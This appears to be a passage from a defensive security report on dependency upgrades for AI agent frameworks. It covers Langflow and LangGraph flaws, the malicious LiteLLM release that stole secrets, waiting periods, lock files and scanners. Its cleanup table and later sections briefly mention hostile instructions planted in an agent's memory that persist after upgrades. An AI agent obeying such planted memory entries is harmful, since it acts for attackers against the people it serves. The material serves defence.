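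If a flaw is equally likely to become public on any day, and the fix comes out the same day, the average wait is half the time between upgrades, or about 46 days for a team that upgrades every 91. Let T be the number of days between upgrades and a the number of days from the public notice to the first attacks. The chance that the server is still vulnerable when attacks begin is

1 − a/T

if a is less than T, and zero otherwise. The table applies this to the first three intervals recorded for Langflow.

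| First known attack after the notice | Weekly upgrades | Monthly upgrades | Quarterly upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 88% | 97% | 99% |
| 5 days | 29% | 83% | 95% |
| 33 days | 0% | 0% | 64% |

These are the chances of being vulnerable when attacks start, not of being broken into. Monthly upgrades would have been enough for the slowest of the three, but even weekly upgrades would usually have been too late for the fastest. Anyone with a server on the open internet therefore needs a way to install urgent fixes outside the normal schedule. If a project's version range excludes the fix, the project stays vulnerable however often the team upgrades.

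### How long projects keep vulnerable versions

Studies of upgrade delays cover software other than agent frameworks. The closest, *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined the public code of 52 language models. Of the 33 projects with files that specified package versions, 25 accepted at least one version with a known flaw. Exact pins were vulnerable in 19.8% of cases and ranges in 28.5%. A range can include both a vulnerable version and its repaired successor, and a new installation would normally get the successor, so the lower figure for pins does not show that they are safer.

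When these projects upgraded a vulnerable package, half of the updates came within 11 days of the fixed release, and the slowest took 502 days. But Liu, Hu and colleagues found security-related changes in only nine of the 52 projects. The 11-day median leaves out upgrades that never happened, so the typical delay is probably much longer. It also counts only the time until maintainers accept the new version into the project's code, and a server running that code may get the upgrade later.

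Research on Java packages has a similar gap. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) covers 44,450 pairs of a vulnerable package and a project that depended on it, but has upgrade dates for only some of them.

Many teams use bots such as GitHub's Dependabot, which check a project's packages on a schedule and propose upgrades. Tanaka and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which projects with automated proposals updated their packages 1.6 times as often as projects without them, though developers accepted only about a third of the proposals. *YUL* (2026) points out that a bot can detect an outdated package only after a developer has uploaded the code, and by then the developer's machine may already be running it.

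One proposal for the LangGraph fix, *chore(deps): update dependency langgraph to v1.0.10* (2026), shows that an upgrade can stall. A bot opened it on March 15, 2026, with automatic acceptance turned on, but it was still open on May 31, with no reason given on the page. The proposal changed only langgraph, so accepting it might have left the old langgraph-checkpoint in place.

AI coding tools can bring old flaws into new projects. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examined the package versions that language models specified in their code. Most of the known flaws in those versions were public before the models' training cutoff, so newer training data alone would not solve the problem. Some flaws were a decade old and affected versions that many web pages mention. If an AI tool pins such a version in a new project, the project is exposed from its first day.

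### The compromised LiteLLM release

Upgrading quickly is also risky, because a new release may be malicious. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the model gateway LiteLLM on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 contained code that searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to an outside server. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) explains that installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the theft, even if no program used the library.

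LiteLLM and NHS Digital disagree about how long the compromised packages were available after their upload at 10:39 UTC. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* puts the quarantine at 13:38, about three hours after the upload. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00, which includes both periods.

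The attack affected people who installed LiteLLM that day without pinning a version, including some who had never chosen to use it. LiteLLM warns that an agent framework could have installed it as a transitive dependency. Users who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier were safe, as were users of LiteLLM's official container image, which pins its dependencies. If the support desk had rebuilt its server at noon from a week-old lock file, it would have installed the old, clean version.

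*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a related demonstration by the security company SafeDep, which showed that a script that passes a security review can become dangerous if it depends on an unpinned package, because the package may change after the review. According to the paper, pins and lock files would prevent this with almost no extra work for the script's author.

A pin specifies a version number. If the lock file also includes checksums, which identify the exact contents of each file, the installer can reject a file that someone has altered under the same version number. A checksum can't show that the original file was safe, so a lock file created during the LiteLLM attack could have recorded the malicious package and its correct checksum. LiteLLM later published checksums for 20 earlier releases after comparing each one with its public source code.

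A waiting period gives others time to discover a malicious release. Dependabot has offered one since July 2025, and several package managers now have a similar option, including uv for Python. Tanaka and colleagues studied 1,462 popular GitHub projects that use Dependabot and found that 135 of them, or 9%, had set a waiting period by the end of April 2026. The most common general delay was seven days, far longer than the higher estimate for LiteLLM. None of the 135 had abandoned the feature entirely. The study did not measure how many attacks waiting periods prevent. A waiting period works only if someone else finds the malicious code before it ends.

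### Weighing a delay against an urgent fix

Let q be the chance that an attacker exploits the old flaw during the waiting period, and m the chance that the new release is malicious and the wait would reveal it. If both attacks would do about the same damage, waiting is the safer choice only when

m > q

Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious in this way. If a Langflow server on the open internet has a 5% chance of a break-in during the week, q is 500 times as large as m, and the owner should upgrade at once. For a routine release that fixes no security flaw, q is zero and waiting a week does little harm. These probabilities are only examples, but the Langflow owner should still upgrade at once even if malicious releases were a hundred times as common.

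How urgently LangGraph's msgpack loader needs upgrading depends on the server. A short wait may be reasonable if the server has the repaired history query, but not if it still has the old query and an open filter.

An owner can also make an urgent upgrade safer without waiting by installing only the version named in the advisory, keeping other packages pinned, and comparing the new package with the public source code. That comparison would have exposed the LiteLLM attack, because the malicious code was never in the project's GitHub repository. If this takes too long, disabling the affected feature can protect the server in the meantime. At the support desk, that might mean removing the filter from the history page.

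*Original Sin of npm* (2026) reports that maintainers of JavaScript packages often release security fixes without labeling them as such. A team that treats only announced fixes as urgent therefore still needs to upgrade regularly, perhaps after a week's wait, to get the unannounced ones.

New versions also need testing. Langflow recommends trying a new version in a separate environment and importing existing workflows before upgrading the main installation. This protects existing work, but the old server remains vulnerable during the tests, and afterwards if nobody shuts it down.

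### What an upgrade leaves behind

An upgrade replaces code. It does not clean up what an attacker did or stored before the upgrade.

| What remains | Why the upgrade does not help | What does help |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in memory | They are ordinary text that the new version also gives to the model | Deleting entries that came from hostile sources |
| Old checkpoints | They are saved data, not part of the package | Deleting old threads and restricting what the loader accepts |
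| Stolen keys | The thief has a copy | Canceling them and issuing new ones |
| An intruder's own programs | They run outside the framework | Rebuilding the server from a clean copy |
| Unsafe settings | They carry over to the new version | Checking each setting against the current advice |
| A program that is still running | It loaded the old code when it started | Restarting it |

The company should cancel the stolen keys immediately, even if that interrupts the service, but it should close the flaw and rebuild the server before issuing new ones. If the flaw is still open or the intruder's program is still running, the attacker can steal the new keys too. Going back to a clean version of the software does not protect credentials that have already been stolen. After the LiteLLM attack, the developers told anyone who had installed a malicious version to treat every credential on the machine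 as stolen.

Some unsafe settings are easy to overlook because they are defaults. LangGraph's permissive checkpoint loader was still the default in November 2026, so an owner who has installed every update may still be using it. It is best to test the strict setting on a copy of the saved data before turning it on.

### Self-hosted and managed services

A company that hosts LangGraph itself has to notice each advisory, work out which packages to change, then install and test them. The vendor of a managed service can do this for every customer at once. LangChain's hosted service was not vulnerable to the SQLite attack, and LiteLLM says the March attack did not affect users of its cloud service.

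Customers of a managed service give up some control in return. They may be unable to delay a suspicious release, inspect the installed versions, or find out about a flaw that the vendor fixed without publishing an advisory. If the support desk uploads its own code to a hosted service, it may still be responsible for the packages the code needs. The vendor's upgrades also won't remove a hostile note from the agent's memory or an email tool the agent should not have. Before relying on a service, a company should ask which packages the vendor upgrades and how customers learn about security problems.

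### What inventories and scanners detect

A software inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the packages in a system and their versions so that a scanner can check them for known flaws. The scanner needs the exact installed versions, from a lock file or the server itself. With only a version range such as "from 1.0, below 2.0", it can't determine whether the server has langchain-core 1.2.4 or 1.2.5.

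A scanner can also miss a vulnerable package that its database leaves out. For the msgpack flaw, GitLab lists langgraph before 1.0.10 but doesn't mention langgraph-checkpoint. A machine with langgraph 1.0.10 and langgraph-checkpoint 3.0.1 would pass that check with the old loader still in place. GitLab's separate record for the cache flaw, *CVE-2026-27794* (2026), could have warned the owner about langgraph-checkpoint, but that flaw was fixed in 4.0.0, one version before the msgpack repair. Upgrading to 4.1.1 for the later JSON flaw happens to bring in all three repairs.

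Databases can produce false alarms as well. OSV's record for CVE-2025-68664 gives 1.2.5 as a fixed version but also lists langchain-core 1.2.5, 1.2.6 and 1.2.7 as affected. The record also lists dozens of related packages, such as langchain-openai, that GitLab's record for langchain-core leaves out. An owner who gets an alarm after upgrading should check the advisory before assuming the upgrade failed.

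A version number also doesn't show how the company uses the package, so an ordinary dependency scanner won't report that the history page accepts any filter, that strict loading is off, or that an agent's notes contain a hostile instruction. The scanner also can't identify a malicious release by its version number until someone has reported that release.

Scanners can even give attackers a way in. The LiteLLM team believes the March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner in its release process that attackers had already compromised. A scanner that only reads a list of packages can run without access to the keys for publishing new versions.

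Inventories are most useful after such an attack if they include dates. LiteLLM published user-contributed scripts that search automated build logs for the two malicious versions. A scan of today's servers could miss a temporary build machine that installed LiteLLM on March 24, had its keys stolen and shut down a few minutes later.
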